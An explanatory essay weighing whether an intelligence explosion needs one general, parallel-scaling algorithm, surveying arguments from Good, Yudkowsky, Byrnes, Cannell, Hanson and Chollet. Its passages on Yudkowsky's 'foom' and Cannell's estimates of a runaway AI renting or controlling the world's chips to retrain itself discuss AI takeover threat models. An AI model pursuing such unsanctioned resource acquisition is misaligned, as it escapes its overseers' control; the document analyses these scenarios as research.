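# Whether recursive self-improvement requires a single general algorithm that exploits parallel hardware

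## The question and its three parts

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement in which each round of progress comes faster than the last, at least for a time. Some people expect an explosion because they think someone will find a single general-purpose algorithm that keeps performing better as it runs on more chips in parallel. Others argue from growth rates, without specifying an algorithm. If an explosion requires the algorithm, any reason to doubt that anyone will find such an algorithm is also a reason to doubt the explosion. Otherwise, a critic who shows that no one will find it still has to answer the growth-rate arguments.

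### Good's argument and what it leaves out

The idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than any person could. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that human intelligence would fall far behind.

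Taken literally, that is one step, in which a machine designs a better machine. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), writes out the repetition as a chain in which AI₁ creates AI₂, AI₂ creates AI₃, and so on. Such a chain can keep improving without producing an explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), identified the weak point as the proportionality thesis, the assumption that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He also described how it might fail. A 10% gain in intelligence might yield only a 5% gain in the next generation, which yields 2.5% in the one after. Every machine would still be better than its maker, as Good said, but the total gain would never exceed about 21%, however many generations followed.

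In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy imagines taking a program that speeds up other programs and running it on its own source code. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more passes it would stop improving. The figures are illustrative, but such diminishing returns are familiar from ordinary engineering. Chalmers adds that intelligence may have a ceiling, or that more intelligent systems may not be better designers.

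Even proportionate gains do not produce acceleration by themselves. If each machine is 10% better than its maker and takes a year to build, capability grows at a steady 10% a year. An explosion requires the rounds to get shorter or the gains per round to get bigger.

Writers define these terms differently. Yampolskiy reserves "recursive self-improvement" for systems that get better at getting better and escape diminishing returns. Ord uses it much more broadly, including cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. The broader usage is more convenient here because it leaves open whether an explosion occurs. Definitions of "explosion" vary too. In September 2026 more than twenty researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published a paper on the subject. According to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște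 o „explozie” periculoasă*, they use the word to mean a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration that packs years of ordinary AI progress into months or less. A lasting tenfold speed-up would meet that definition, because five years of progress would take six months. But once the pace had settled, no round of improvement would come faster than the one before. Ord thinks a plain tenfold speed-up would already bring many of the dangers people associate with an explosion, so the pace may be unmanageable even without one.

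### Three claims

People who tie the explosion to an algorithm tend to run three claims together:

- **Existence.** There is a general algorithm: one learning or search procedure that reaches high performance across unlike tasks without a redesign for each.
- **Scaling.** The performance of that algorithm keeps rising as people add parallel hardware, meaning many processors working at the same time.
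- **Necessity.** An intelligence explosion needs both.

Good's argument for the intelligence explosion contains no premise about algorithms or processors. He argues for parallel hardware separately, and only for the first ultraintelligent machine. He estimated that computers would probably become about a million times faster than the brain, measured in pulses per second. But the human cortex has some five billion neurons working in parallel, so he thought it "fairly probable" that the machine would need to be "ultraparallel". He added that ultraparallel working might not be essential, because the brain needs redundancy to cope with unreliable neurons, and a machine made of reliable parts might manage with far fewer operations. His concluding section omits this qualification. He wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design the later ones, and he declined to guess on what principles.

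The phrase "single general algorithm" also needs defining. An algorithm is general if it does well across unlike tasks, simple if it has a short description, and single if one procedure does work that several might have shared. The machine Good imagined would have been general but not single, because it had a large artificial neural net working closely with a conventional computer for the more formal operations, plus a big information-retrieval installation. A sorting routine is single and simple but not general. Exhaustive search, which tries every possible program up to some length and keeps one that provably does better, is single, simple and general. Yampolskiy notes that it would find an improvement if one existed, but that the computation required is infeasible. So the claim that such an algorithm exists is trivial unless "high performance" means performance with a feasible amount of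 computation.

A short learning procedure can produce a very complicated system. In a 1950 passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Alan Turing hoped that a child's brain contained "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". A machine built that way would start simple and become complex as it learned. The complexity of a trained system therefore doesn't show that the procedure behind it was complex.

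"Single" can also mean that one algorithm lasts throughout the process. According to Yampolskiy, recursive self-improvement is the only kind of self-improvement that could repeatedly replace the original algorithm with a completely different approach. On this account, one algorithm might do everything at any given moment, but no algorithm would last through the whole process. The necessity claim could still hold in a weaker sense, because the process may need a general algorithm to get started, whatever replaces it later.

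The existence and scaling claims are not sufficient for an explosion, even if both are true. If the algorithm's owner just keeps buying chips, the system improves only as fast as the owner buys them. Yampolskiy does not count this as recursive self-improvement, because the system has not become better at improving itself. To qualify, it would have to engineer a faster kind of memory, for example, instead of acquiring more of the old kind. Muehlhauser (2012) adopts a definition of intelligence that has a similar effect. It is the capacity for efficient optimization across many domains, where efficiency is optimizing power divided by the resources used. By that measure, a system that achieves twice as much with twice the chips is no more intelligent than before. For an explosion, the extra performance has to go into AI research, and that research has to improve performance enough in return.

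Raw hardware is weaker still as a sufficient condition. Even the inventor Ray Kurzweil, a leading enthusiast for hardware trends, writes in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence* that computing speed and memory will not automatically give human-level intelligence, including in massively parallel neural nets, because the organization of those resources matters at least as much as their quantity.

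Refuting the necessity claim, by contrast, takes only one workable route to an explosion without such an algorithm. Chalmers's requirements leave room for one. He asks for some capacity, such as programming ability, whose growth brings at least proportionate growth in the ability to create systems with that same capacity. This condition doesn't require the capacity to come from one procedure. The argument from growth rates doesn't specify a special algorithm either. HotNews.ro reports the September 2026 paper's claim that, once AI systems reach expert level in AI research, one developer could direct a workforce equivalent to "millions" of top human researchers. Running so many researchers at once would, however, plainly take a great many processors.

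### Why hardware now means parallel hardware

For decades computers got faster largely because each processor ran through its steps faster. Good expected large machines to reach a billion pulses per second by 1980. Mass-market processors reached that speed around 2000, and within a few years clock speeds had nearly stopped rising. Engineers had lowered the voltage each time they shrank the transistors, which kept the heat down as the clock sped up. By the mid-2000s they could lower the voltage little further, and a much faster clock would have overheated the chip. Manufacturers began putting several processors on each chip instead, and the chips that train today's AI systems contain thousands of small arithmetic units. Anyone who wants much more computing power now buys more units and runs them side by side. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* cites an estimate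 by the research group Epoch AI that the total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022.

How much a job gains from this depends on how much of it people can divide up. The standard formula is Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Here n is the number of processors, and p is the share of the original running time that they can split evenly. The remainder, 1 − p, is the serial bottleneck. It consists of steps that must run one after another, so adding processors does not shorten them. Suppose a job needs 100 hours on one processor and p = 0.95. A thousand processors reduce the 95 divisible hours to 0.095 of an hour, but the other five hours remain, so the job takes 5.095 hours, a speed-up of about 19.6. Even with unlimited processors, the speed-up could not exceed 20. Most of the gain comes from the first hundred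 processors, which give a speed-up of 16.8. A 500-fold speed-up from a thousand processors would require p to be about 0.999.

The law assumes a job of fixed size. If people use the extra processors to attempt larger jobs, and the serial part grows more slowly than the rest, the limit on speedup rises. The speedup that extra processors can bring to AI training and AI research depends heavily on what share of the work is serial, which is an empirical question.

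The scaling claim also requires performance to improve, beyond computations finishing sooner. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad cites Thompson and colleagues (2022), who found that exponential improvements in hardware produced only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. Thorstad counts this as evidence against an intelligence explosion. For chess, at least, the shape of the curve depends on the measure used. Ord points out that Elo ratings, the usual measure of chess strength, are logarithms of a more basic quantity that determines the odds of one player beating another, so the same steady rating gains look exponential when plotted as odds. Performance kept rising on either scale, which is enough for the scaling claim. The worry is that each equal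 step in rating required multiplying the hardware again.

### Exponential, faster than exponential, singular

A quantity grows exponentially if it doubles in equal periods, however short those periods are. It grows faster than exponentially if the doubling time keeps shrinking towards zero. Growth is singular if the quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that the last two are different, though people often treat them as the same, partly because the most common growth equations produce either both or neither.

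Three schedules of doubling make the difference visible. In each, the first doubling takes one year.

| Time taken by successive doublings, in years | Kind of growth | Complete after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, … | Exponential | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | Faster than exponential, not singular | 3 | 82 | 12,366 |
| 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | Singular | infinitely many | undefined | undefined |

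In the bottom row, the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The doublings after the first take half as long as the whole series, so the total time in years is S = 1 + S/2, which gives S = 2. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into two years. The first ten, a factor of 1,024, finish about 17 hours before the two years end, and all the rest fit into those 17 hours. Doublings also get faster in the middle row, but the sum of their times, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, has no upper limit, so there is no date by which infinitely many are complete.

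Ord takes a version of the halving example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985. Suppose AI systems do the research that doubles computing speed. Each doubling makes those systems twice as fast, so the next one takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the total time is 2 + 1 + 1/2 + … = 4 years, at which point speed would be infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to go to infinity this way. The model may fit for a while and then stop fitting.

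In Solomonoff's example, each doubling happens when a system produces its successor, and Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. Singular growth requires generation times to fall towards zero quickly enough for their total to stay finite. If every generation took one month, only twelve would fit into a year, and twelve finite improvements cannot add up to infinity, however large they are. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero, because a feedback loop through chip manufacturing can take decades and one through pretraining, the main training run of a new model, takes months.

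Amdahl's law makes that doubt more precise. If a round of research takes 100 days and five of those days go to steps that must run in sequence, parallel hardware can't shorten the round to less than five days, a twentyfold speedup. Going further requires faster processors or methods with fewer sequential steps. Solomonoff assumed that processor speed would keep doubling, but for single processors that trend stalled twenty years after he wrote.

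## The case that one simple, scalable algorithm would start an explosion

In its strongest form, this view needs more than a general algorithm whose performance rises with parallel hardware. The full argument goes:

1. There is a general algorithm simple enough for a small team to find, and nobody has found it yet.
2. Once researchers have the main idea, little work separates a weak version from one that matches the best human researchers.
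3. The algorithm needs far less computing power than its finders can get hold of.
4. It performs better as it gets more parallel hardware, well past the human level.
5. At that level it can do AI research, including research on its own design.
6. Each improvement makes it so much better at research that the next one comes sooner.

If all of this is true, an explosion follows soon after the discovery, perhaps within days. The view's two best-known defenders don't make exactly these claims. Eliezer Yudkowsky relies mostly on the idea of an AI rewriting itself. Steven Byrnes thinks the algorithm would quickly become superhuman even if it never did any AI research.

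### Yudkowsky on insight and feedback

In late 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated in a long series of blog posts whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts. Yudkowsky expected AI to pull far ahead of every other intelligence over weeks or hours, which he called "foom".

One reason was that he thought progress depends on insights, meaning pieces of knowledge that make a wide range of problems much easier to solve, as calculus did in physics. He thought AI could stay weak for decades because it lacked the right insights, and then a few last changes to its design might make it extraordinarily capable. Hanson replied that minds, like cities, mostly improve by getting many details right.

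Yudkowsky cited the step from chimpanzee to human as a precedent. The two species share about 95% of their DNA and their brains have similar gross anatomy, yet humans have achieved far more. He took this as only a light suggestion that general intelligence has a threshold, like a machine that becomes far more powerful once someone adds the last gear. But the two lineages separated long enough ago for many smaller changes to add up, and some of the difference might come from motivation, such as greater curiosity.

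Yudkowsky also drew a lesson about hardware from the same comparison. The human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our body size, and the prefrontal cortex is about six times as large. Evolution therefore reached human intelligence without multiplying computing power a hundredfold, even though the hardware it added was strictly parallel. He inferred that a well-designed mind could gain more from extra hardware than chess programs do. This is weak evidence for the scaling claim, because evolution reorganised the brain while enlarging it, and Yudkowsky thought the reorganisation almost certainly mattered much more than the size.

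Yudkowsky illustrated the feedback loop with a bond. If you spend the interest every year, your total return grows in a straight line, y = mt. If you reinvest it, growth depends on how much you already have, so dy/dt = my and the total grows exponentially. Human brains have stayed roughly constant while human knowledge accumulated, but an AI that rewrote its own algorithm would be changing the thing that does the research. He doubted that anyone could solve such equations for a real AI, but used them to explain why he didn't expect past trends to continue.

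Yudkowsky did not think feedback guarantees an explosion. As in Yampolskiy's example, a program that optimises its own code might soon stop improving. EURISKO, an early AI program that modified its own problem-solving rules, made some useful changes and then stopped making progress. Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron leads to an average of 1.0006 new ones, their number grows about 400-fold over ten thousand generations, but if the average is 0.9994, only about one in 400 remains. He thought a self-improving AI would likewise either level off or explode, with only a very narrow range of outcomes in between.

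That range is wider than he suggested. Suppose growth follows dy/dt = √y, so that the growth rate rises less than proportionately with y. Then y grows roughly as the square of the elapsed time, which means it keeps growing without ever exploding. The same is true for other powers of y between zero and one. We can't tell from the chain reaction analogy whether AI research is like this.

Yudkowsky's argument also depends less on a single algorithm and parallel chips than people often assume. He had earlier described intelligence as the work of many interdependent parts. In the scenario he feared most, an AI that was dumber than its programmers but much faster improved itself until it understood its own workings. He suspected that the brain is so parallel mostly because its neurons are slow, firing perhaps a hundred times a second. A cluster of processors running at two billion cycles a second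 might think better with less total computing power. He guessed that a desktop computer of the time could run a mind comparable to a human's, but said he had "no real numbers behind it".

### Byrnes's simple core

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025), who works on the safety of brain-like AI, defends a view much closer to the single algorithm. He thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has yet discovered, a learning algorithm that starts out knowing almost nothing and can work out how to do almost anything. His main evidence is the human cortex, which he regards as more or less one learning algorithm. People all have basically the same brain design, and they can learn industrial design or how to operate an unfamiliar robot without a new one. Byrnes thinks that no human or machine will have to adapt powerful AI to each industry, contrary to what most people who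 expect such AI assume.

Byrnes thinks language models lack this core because nearly all their power comes from imitating human text. A model that sees people write something in a certain context learns to write it there too, whereas a person who hears something puzzling is more likely to ask what it means. Imitation produces impressive abilities quickly, but he thinks it can't take models much beyond what humans already know. Children who grow up without a grammatical language invent one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language, but he says a language model trained on no grammatical text would not.

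He concludes that language models will never found a company and build it to a billion dollars a year without human help, whatever further training or tools they get. This claim is the part of his case most open to challenge, because he states it as a belief and doesn't defend it in the essay. He expected to find out quite soon whether it was true. If he is wrong, the new algorithm may arrive in a world that already has superhuman AI.

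Byrnes guesses that one consumer gaming GPU, a chip designed for graphics, could run a human-level AI at human speed and even train it from scratch. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he estimates the computation needed to run it. He puts the number of signals crossing the brain's synapses each second at between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴, and allows one arithmetic operation for each. He then argues that a sensible program would need perhaps 100 times less, because it would run the brain's algorithm directly instead of simulating the neurons that run it. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers much faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. He admits that he doesn't justify the factor of 100. Even without it, he thinks 10¹⁴ operations per second is more than enough, and he gave 75% odds that a high-end gaming PC of 2023 would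 be sufficient. The median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷, which is 3,000 times higher.

Byrnes expects training to take a thousandth of the computation used for the largest language models of 2022. He puts GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². He expects researchers to use about ten data-centre chips. At 10¹⁵ operations per second each, ten chips would finish in 23 days if they never sat idle, which is close to the couple of weeks he predicts.

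Byrnes infers a fast takeoff mainly from the simplicity of the core algorithm. Once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, he expects superintelligence to take between zero and 30 more person-years of research. He expects AI of this kind to go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence in two years at most. His example is AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go by playing against itself. Reaching the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but going far beyond it took little more. Developers could then give the new AI more neurons, run it faster and make more copies of it. Byrnes says anyone who expects a slow takeoff has to name a bottleneck that lets the system do impressive things but keeps it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't think of one.

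None of this requires AI systems to do AI research. Byrnes expects that they could, but thinks it would only shorten an already short period. He describes a sudden jump that could set off an intelligence explosion. This bears on whether such an algorithm would be enough to start one, but gives no reason to think an explosion needs such an algorithm.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied in the comments that a wasteful version of the algorithm would come first. He expects someone to automate large parts of AI research on a much bigger cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. He also interprets AlphaZero differently. He estimates that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one took 30 to 300 times more computation, with each tenfold increase adding two to four standard deviations of human skill. For AI systems that match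 top humans, he expects a tenfold increase to add about 1.2 standard deviations. At that rate, the same improvement of about 5.5 standard deviations would take nearly 40,000 times more computation.

Another commenter pointed out that a fairly simple core could still consist of twenty innovations, each hard to find. Evolution works in small steps, so each innovation would probably have been useful by itself. Byrnes replies that partial versions would do nothing that language models can't already do, so they would look unimpressive until the work was nearly finished. This is true only if nobody can find a good use for the partial versions, alone or combined with a language model.

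If machine-learning methods mature through a long series of discoveries, a new algorithm would probably take years to mature too. The history of language models is a partial test of this. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Their small-scale experiments on key innovations accounted for less than a factor of ten. In a February 2026 post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes draws on their work and estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have improved efficiency by less than a factor of ten, not counting the adoption of the transformer (the network design behind language models) with well-chosen settings. This fits his view that researchers get close to the ceiling of a method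 quickly. He doesn't consider it strong evidence, and his estimate leaves out gains from better data and from methods that let models handle longer texts.

### What a hardware overhang adds

A hardware overhang is a stock of computing power that is immediately available to a newly discovered algorithm and far larger than the algorithm needs. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and uses them to run older AI systems. Its researchers discover an algorithm that needs only 100 chips to perform as well as a good human researcher. They stop the old jobs and load the new software, without having to build a factory or wait for a delivery. The company now has 1,000 times the computing power that one such system needs.

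The company could run 1,000 copies of the trained system. Making them is quick, but the gain depends on how well they can divide up the research. If output rises in proportion to the number of researchers, the company gets 1,000 times as much. If output rises with the square root of that number, it gets about 32 times as much. With the 5% serial bottleneck from the earlier Amdahl's law example, it gets just under 20 times as much. If every chip is running a researcher, no chips are left to test the researchers' ideas.

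Each copy also has to be good enough to do the work. Yudkowsky noted that a large human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees together can't do what one human can. He thought a thousand scientists who could share ideas only by talking would achieve much less than one mind that had read all the papers and could connect them directly.

That is an argument for one system 1,000 times larger. Choosing it assumes that performance keeps rising with size, and that the chips can exchange data fast enough to work as a single system. The larger system would usually need training too, which takes time and more computing power. Yudkowsky allowed that the returns might be poor. An AI midway between brute-force search and human understanding might need 10,000 times the hardware to improve itself ten times faster. If the same relationship held at smaller scales, a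 thousandfold increase in hardware would make it improve itself about 5.6 times faster, which is still a big gain.

In *linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai*, the research group MIT FutureTech reports evidence from language models that some innovations improve training efficiency more in larger training runs, and that these account for most of the past decade's efficiency gains. Such an algorithm would favour a single large system, because a modest advantage on 100 chips could be much larger on 100,000. But this pattern would also mean that some past software progress depended on hardware growth, so progress might slow if the stock of chips stayed fixed. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that such algorithms could support a case either for or against a software-driven explosion.

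The example assumes that the first good version needs only 100 chips. If it needs all 100,000, as Greenblatt's reply to Byrnes would suggest, the company gets one researcher and no overhang. Each later halving of the requirement would double the number of copies, so the company's AI workforce would grow only as fast as its software improved. Byrnes thinks the overhang already exists because he estimates that ordinary gaming PCs are enough. They disagree largely about how inefficient the first version would be.

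### Would the discovery cause a jump?

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers whether AI is likely to advance in a sudden jump. The research group measured a jump by how many years of earlier progress it delivered at once. Jumps of more than ten years seem to be rare in any technology, and the group had verified only about five. It then looked for reasons to think AI would be an exception.

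The "one algorithm" argument for an explosion is that a simple technology may take only a few steps to discover, and if it is also very valuable, each step could bring enormous progress. Intelligence might be such a technology, since it evolved relatively quickly. But deep learning, the training of large neural networks, may already be the algorithm and need only adjustment and more hardware. In that case, no discovery would remain to cause a jump, and we would normally expect steady progress as hardware accumulates.

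AI Impacts finds the argument weak because people have invented many simple things, yet jumps are rare. It would change its mind if someone showed that intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions, and that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps. Byrnes concedes that such breakthroughs are rare but lists exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and arguably nuclear chain reactions. Rarity is a good reason to start out sceptical, but the dispute depends on whether he is right that the cortex demonstrates an undiscovered algorithm.

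AI Impacts also doubts the chimpanzee precedent. Evolution wasn't selecting for skill at science or engineering, so human success at them doesn't show that evolution suddenly became more successful at improving brains. Language and shared knowledge may explain much of that success. As for brain size, if extra hardware brought outsized gains, developers would probably use enormous amounts of it long before reaching human-level AI.

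Its objection to the overhang argument is that all software is easy to copy. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines, but each copy replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Copying can amplify an existing jump but can't easily create one. In the example of the 100,000 chips, the size of the jump depends on how good the old software was.

AI Impacts treats the intelligence explosion as a separate argument. It says feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast enough, for long enough, to dominate the world, so it wants specific evidence that this one would. It also notes that an explosion would not strictly be a jump, because each step might be only slightly faster than the last. Someone could therefore accept its arguments against sudden discoveries and still expect an explosion. AI Impacts regards the question as open.

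### Cannell accepts the algorithm and doubts the fast explosion

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has studied neuroscience and deep learning, accepts much of the premise about the algorithm. In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* he supports the "one learning algorithm" hypothesis, which says that the brain relies mainly on general learning and much less on mechanisms that evolved for particular tasks. But in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* he calls an explosion within days or hours possible but unlikely.

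He thinks researchers have already found the algorithm. Evolution arrived at similar solutions in several distant lineages, and AI researchers have rediscovered them in neural networks that approximate Bayesian inference, the updating of beliefs in proportion to the evidence. Given how much searching has already happened, he doubts that a radically different design exists that is just as general and thousands or millions of times more efficient.

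Cannell also thinks brains are close to the practical limits of efficiency. He estimates that a brain performs about 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second on ten watts. Yudkowsky had suggested that an AI could be about a million times more efficient, which would leave roughly one electronvolt per operation. Cannell says that is below the practical minimum for reliable conventional computing. But this is a limit on energy per operation, so it doesn't prevent an AI from outthinking a brain by using far more power.

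Cannell also rejects Yudkowsky's preference for serial speed. A modern chip has close to 100 billion transistors, and a purely serial program would leave nearly all of them idle at any moment. He argues that physics allows efficient computing only in parallel, and that the systems leading towards general AI are highly parallel for this reason. So he accepts a general algorithm that exploits parallel hardware but doesn't expect it to start an explosion within days.

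His most concrete argument is about how long each round of self-improvement would take. An AI that designs a better learning algorithm has to train a new system with it. When GPT-4 was among the largest networks anyone had trained, Cannell counted fewer than a million high-end AI chips in the world, which together could perform about 10²⁶ operations a day. He estimated that training a human-level system takes between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations, and assumed that each level above that needs ten times as many as the one before. At the high end, training the first level above human would take all the chips ten days. At the low end, the first two levels would take a little over a day in total, and the third would take another ten. An AI would also struggle to get every chip. Cannell guessed that about 10% were available to rent, and that training across scattered data centres might waste 90% to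 99% of the computing power.

The chip count is now out of date. At the growth rate Epoch AI estimates, the stock of chips increases tenfold in about two years, and each tenfold increase allows one more level in the same time. Cannell replies that every year without an explosion also gives the world better tools and more capable AI, so a runaway system would have to leap further to get ahead of everyone else.

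The training estimate matters even more. Byrnes's figure of 2 × 10²² operations is 50 to 5,000 times lower than Cannell's. The chips Cannell counted could in principle perform that many operations in about 17 seconds, although no real training run would be split so evenly among them. Retraining would hardly slow an explosion if Byrnes is right, but if Cannell is right, even an AI that controlled every chip would soon wait days or weeks for each new generation.

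For a fast explosion, there must also still be much better versions of the algorithm to find, and training them must take little enough compute for each round to finish quickly. Cannell's limits apply to an explosion lasting hours, days or weeks, but don't rule out a slower one that takes years as factories produce more chips.

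## The case that no such algorithm exists

Yudkowsky, Byrnes and Cannell disagree about how fast an intelligence explosion could go, but all three think a good general design accounts for much of a mind's power. The opposing view is that most of that power comes from content, the facts, skills and tools a mind has picked up for particular jobs. A surgeon and a tax lawyer have much the same kind of brain, but neither can do the other's work. If capability generally works this way, a system with a better learning algorithm would still have nearly everything to learn. Progress would come from many small improvements in different areas, and no single discovery would improve every ability at once.

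### Hanson on small insights

Early in Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 debate, Hanson described an imaginary company, UberTool, that develops tools for improving its own tools. It sells almost nothing and keeps reinvesting its improvements until it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this could work, then described how the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come close to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. Six years later his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because good tools need thousands of small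 insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them.

Yudkowsky didn't consider this a fair test of an AI that rewrites itself, because better software left the brains of Engelbart's team unchanged.

Hanson took a similar lesson from Douglas Lenat, who wrote the self-modifying program EURISKO. Lenat concluded that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little. He then built Cyc, a huge database of common-sense facts that people entered by hand. Yudkowsky thought almost all the knowledge in Cyc was fake. He suggested replacing every English name in it with a random symbol, and expected that the program could then do very little. Hanson answered that the same treatment would ruin a person's ability to hold a conversation.

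Language models have since provided evidence for both sides. Hanson had called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. Developers have used that approach to get much closer to human-level intelligence than his remark suggests, without entering the facts by hand. But Hanson also said that any AI would have to inherit big chunks of what humans already know, and language models do inherit such knowledge from the human writing they are trained on.

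Hanson developed his comparison of minds with cities in a 2010 post, where he imagined a master theory of cities. Its discoverers design a city so good that everyone moves there, then use the profits to find an even better theory. Nobody expects this, he wrote, because New York works well for many reasons that no one fully understands. When he and Yudkowsky debated again in 2011, Yudkowsky said intelligence was more like a car, a machine that somebody can build to perform a particular function.

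Analogies can't settle this, and Hanson agreed that the key question was how big the undiscovered insights are. Yudkowsky thought human reasoning had so many visible flaws that large improvements must be possible. He guessed that the thinking part of science could go at least a thousand times faster if scientists stopped chasing red herrings and clinging to silly ideas. Hanson replied that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car.

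Hanson cited research on innovation which found that most of its value comes from many small advances. He said AI was similar, since recent successes such as Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, had combined many small contributions. He also observed that most AI successes came when hardware got cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power. This partly supports the other side's scaling claim.

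Small innovations also spread. If a team has thirty insights that its rivals lack, and the rivals have thirty that the team lacks, the team may have little overall lead, and leaks will shrink it further. Yudkowsky objected that AI projects mostly wrote their own code, and that systems with different designs couldn't easily exchange what they had learned. Hanson expected designs to converge, as they do in most technologies. His prediction has held up well so far, since nearly all leading language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017.

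In *AI risk, again* (2023), Hanson applied the argument to the alarm over ChatGPT. He wrote that a small venture could overtake the world only if it stumbled on a single extremely potent innovation and stopped everyone else from using it. The resulting system would also have to manage its own enormous coordination problems. In *What are reasonable AI fears?* (2023), he added that advances are quite rarely very lumpy, quite rarely improve abilities broadly, and, when powerful, quite rarely stay secret for long. If one advance in ten had each trait, and the traits were independent, only one in a thousand would have all three. But they may not be independent. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that an ability to self-improve could produce both a sudden jump and broad gains.

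Hanson still expects very fast growth. He thinks the world economy will probably go through a transition of about a decade some time in the next few centuries, after which output may double every few months instead of every fifteen years. The most likely cause is AI, and a still faster period might plausibly follow within a year or two. But he finds it far-fetched that one tiny project would suddenly become more powerful than everyone else put together. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion*, also reject the idea of one giant mind that bootstraps itself. They expect development to be plural and social, and they deny that intelligence is a single quantity.

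### Chollet on specialised minds

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, made a broader argument in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that general intelligence does not exist, and that humans are specialised in being human just as octopuses are specialised in being octopuses. He cited the no-free-lunch theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats random guessing across all possible problems. He also thought intelligence depended so much on a body, an upbringing and a culture that improving the brain alone would achieve little.

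Yudkowsky, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that generality comes in degrees, with coin flips as his example. A predictor that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal for one particular bent coin and poor for most others. Laplace's rule of succession adjusts its prediction after each flip. After M heads and N tails, it puts the chance of heads next at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), so after four heads and no tails it gives 5/6. It soon does well with any biased coin. But if heads and tails strictly alternate, it stays close to 1/2 forever, while a person would spot the pattern. The person is more general than Laplace's rule, and the rule is more general than the fixed guess, even though none of them would do well on every possible sequence. Yudkowsky argued that humans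 are more general than octopuses in the same sense, and that this is why humans have walked on the Moon.

Chollet pointed out that children who grow up in the wild, without human culture, don't develop human intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that children have reliably grown up around other people, so there was no selection pressure for a brain that could develop without them, though an engineer might be able to build one. He accepted that any mind needs some experience of a new problem, but said this doesn't settle whether it needs three days or three decades.

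Chollet also argued that if brains were what mattered, people with exceptionally high IQs would have exceptional power over the world, and they don't. Yudkowsky answered that all humans have nearly the same brain design, so the differences between them tell us little about what other designs could do. No human could have worked out the strategy of Go alone and then beaten the best players. AlphaGo Zero, the forerunner of AlphaZero, did so in three days of playing against itself. This result is a good counterexample to using the best humans as an upper limit, but it is weaker evidence about general ability. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can practise without any contact with the outside world.

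The rest of Chollet's case doesn't depend on what "general" means. He regarded civilisation as already self-improving, since people use science and tools to make better ones, but he thought its problem-solving ability had improved only linearly. He judged that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous fifty years. He said that when one part of a system improves, other parts become bottlenecks.

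Yudkowsky answered that world economic output has grown exponentially because people keep finding ways around bottlenecks. This refutes Chollet's claim that self-improving systems can't grow exponentially in practice, but it doesn't show that science has accelerated. Yudkowsky broadly agreed that it hasn't in recent decades. He blamed human bureaucracies, which he didn't expect to hold back a single AI, but he gave no evidence for this in his reply.

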